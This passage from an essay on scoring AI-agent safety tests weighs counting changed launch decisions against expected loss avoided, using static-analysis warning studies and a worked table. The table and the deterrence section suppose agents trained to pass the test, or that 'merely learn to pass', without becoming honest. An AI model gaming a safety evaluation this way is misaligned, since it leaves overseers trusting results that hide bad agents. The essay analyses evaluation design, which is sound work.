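This rule gives toolmakers a reason to fix problems other than inaccuracy. About once a week, engineers complained that one checker's warning was mistaken, though it was right each time. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the warning.

The timing of a finding also affects whether people act on it. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, cite Facebook's experience with its own checker. Engineers fixed about 20% of the problems when they received them separately from their current work, and more than 70% when they saw the same findings during code review. A release panel may likewise be more willing to act on a result it receives before settling on a launch date.

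Google's clicks are only a rough measure of whether engineers acted, because more than 99% of results got no reaction. Luo and colleagues note that the platform originally produced about 93,000 results a day, which drew 716 positive reactions and 48 negative ones. Code warnings are also quick to check and usually easy to fix. The same rule would suit a detector that raises frequent minor alerts, but it could lead a developer to switch off a correct warning of a rare disaster because managers kept ignoring it.

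### Objections to counting changed decisions

A developer could score a test by the expected loss it avoids instead of the number of decisions it changes. This answers some objections to the measure fully and others only in part. These figures come from the office-agent example:

| What happens | Launches delayed | Expected saving per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses the test as planned | 13.5% | $19,250 |
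| Evaluators flag every agent | 100% | −$17,500 |
| The developer ignores half of the flags | 6.8% | $9,625 |
| Teams expect the test and build half as many bad agents | 11.8% | $22,125 |
| Teams train agents to pass, and the test catches only 20% of bad ones | 10.5% | $1,250 |

Evaluators may raise false alarms if their pay depends on how many decisions they change, because flagging every agent gives them a perfect score. Scoring the expected value of the changed decisions rather than their number addresses this problem, because needless delays turn the saving into a loss. This works only if someone other than the evaluators estimates the losses and carries out the later checks.

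**Developers may stage easy concessions.** Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem at Amazon, where the share of warnings that engineers fix is higher for rules with easy fixes. Removing a password from code is simple, while replacing a weak encryption method may require changes to other systems. Trivial concessions add little when changed decisions are weighted by expected value. But a developer could still inflate both the count and the estimated saving by filing an ambitious launch plan it never means to carry out, then "retreating" after the test. To check that the plan was real, an auditor would need other evidence, such as customer contracts or a budget.

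**A test can deter bad behaviour even if nobody fails it.** In Luo and colleagues' study, 246 engineers received a warning about leaving files open. Of the 62 who later wrote code where the rule applied, 48 got it right without another warning. The number of warnings and the share fixed both leave out this later correct code. Some of the 48 would probably have got it right anyway. The study had no comparison group to show how many, and it followed engineers only after a mistake.

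Expected value includes deterrence only if the comparison is with a world in which nobody expected the test. A developer could estimate deterrence by warning a random half of its product teams about the test and then testing every team's agent. It would also need tests the teams had not seen, because the number of delays falls both when agents become more honest and when they merely learn to pass, as the last two rows of the table show.

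Expected value already counts the results that leave the plan alone, which mostly answers the objection that counting changed decisions ignores the value of a confirmed safe result. A safe result can also change a decision directly. If the chance of a bad agent were 20% before the test, the developer would keep the approval step by default, and a safe result would lower the chance to about 5% and let the developer remove the step. Reassurance that would never affect what anyone does adds nothing to expected value. Chou and colleagues point out that some experiments are meant only for learning, and Netflix runs some that it will never launch. The record of such a test could name the later decision it might inform.

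Evaluators don't control the decision-maker, so it would be unfair to mark down a good test because managers ignored it. The developer can report both the test's value if people act on it as planned ($19,250) and the value it achieved when they ignored half of the flags ($9,625). Evaluators are responsible for part of the gap if their report was late or confusing, as Google's reworded warning shows.

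Ignoring a result can also be the right choice. The Wisconsin judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it every time would have led to significantly more mistakes about who would miss court or commit a violent crime.
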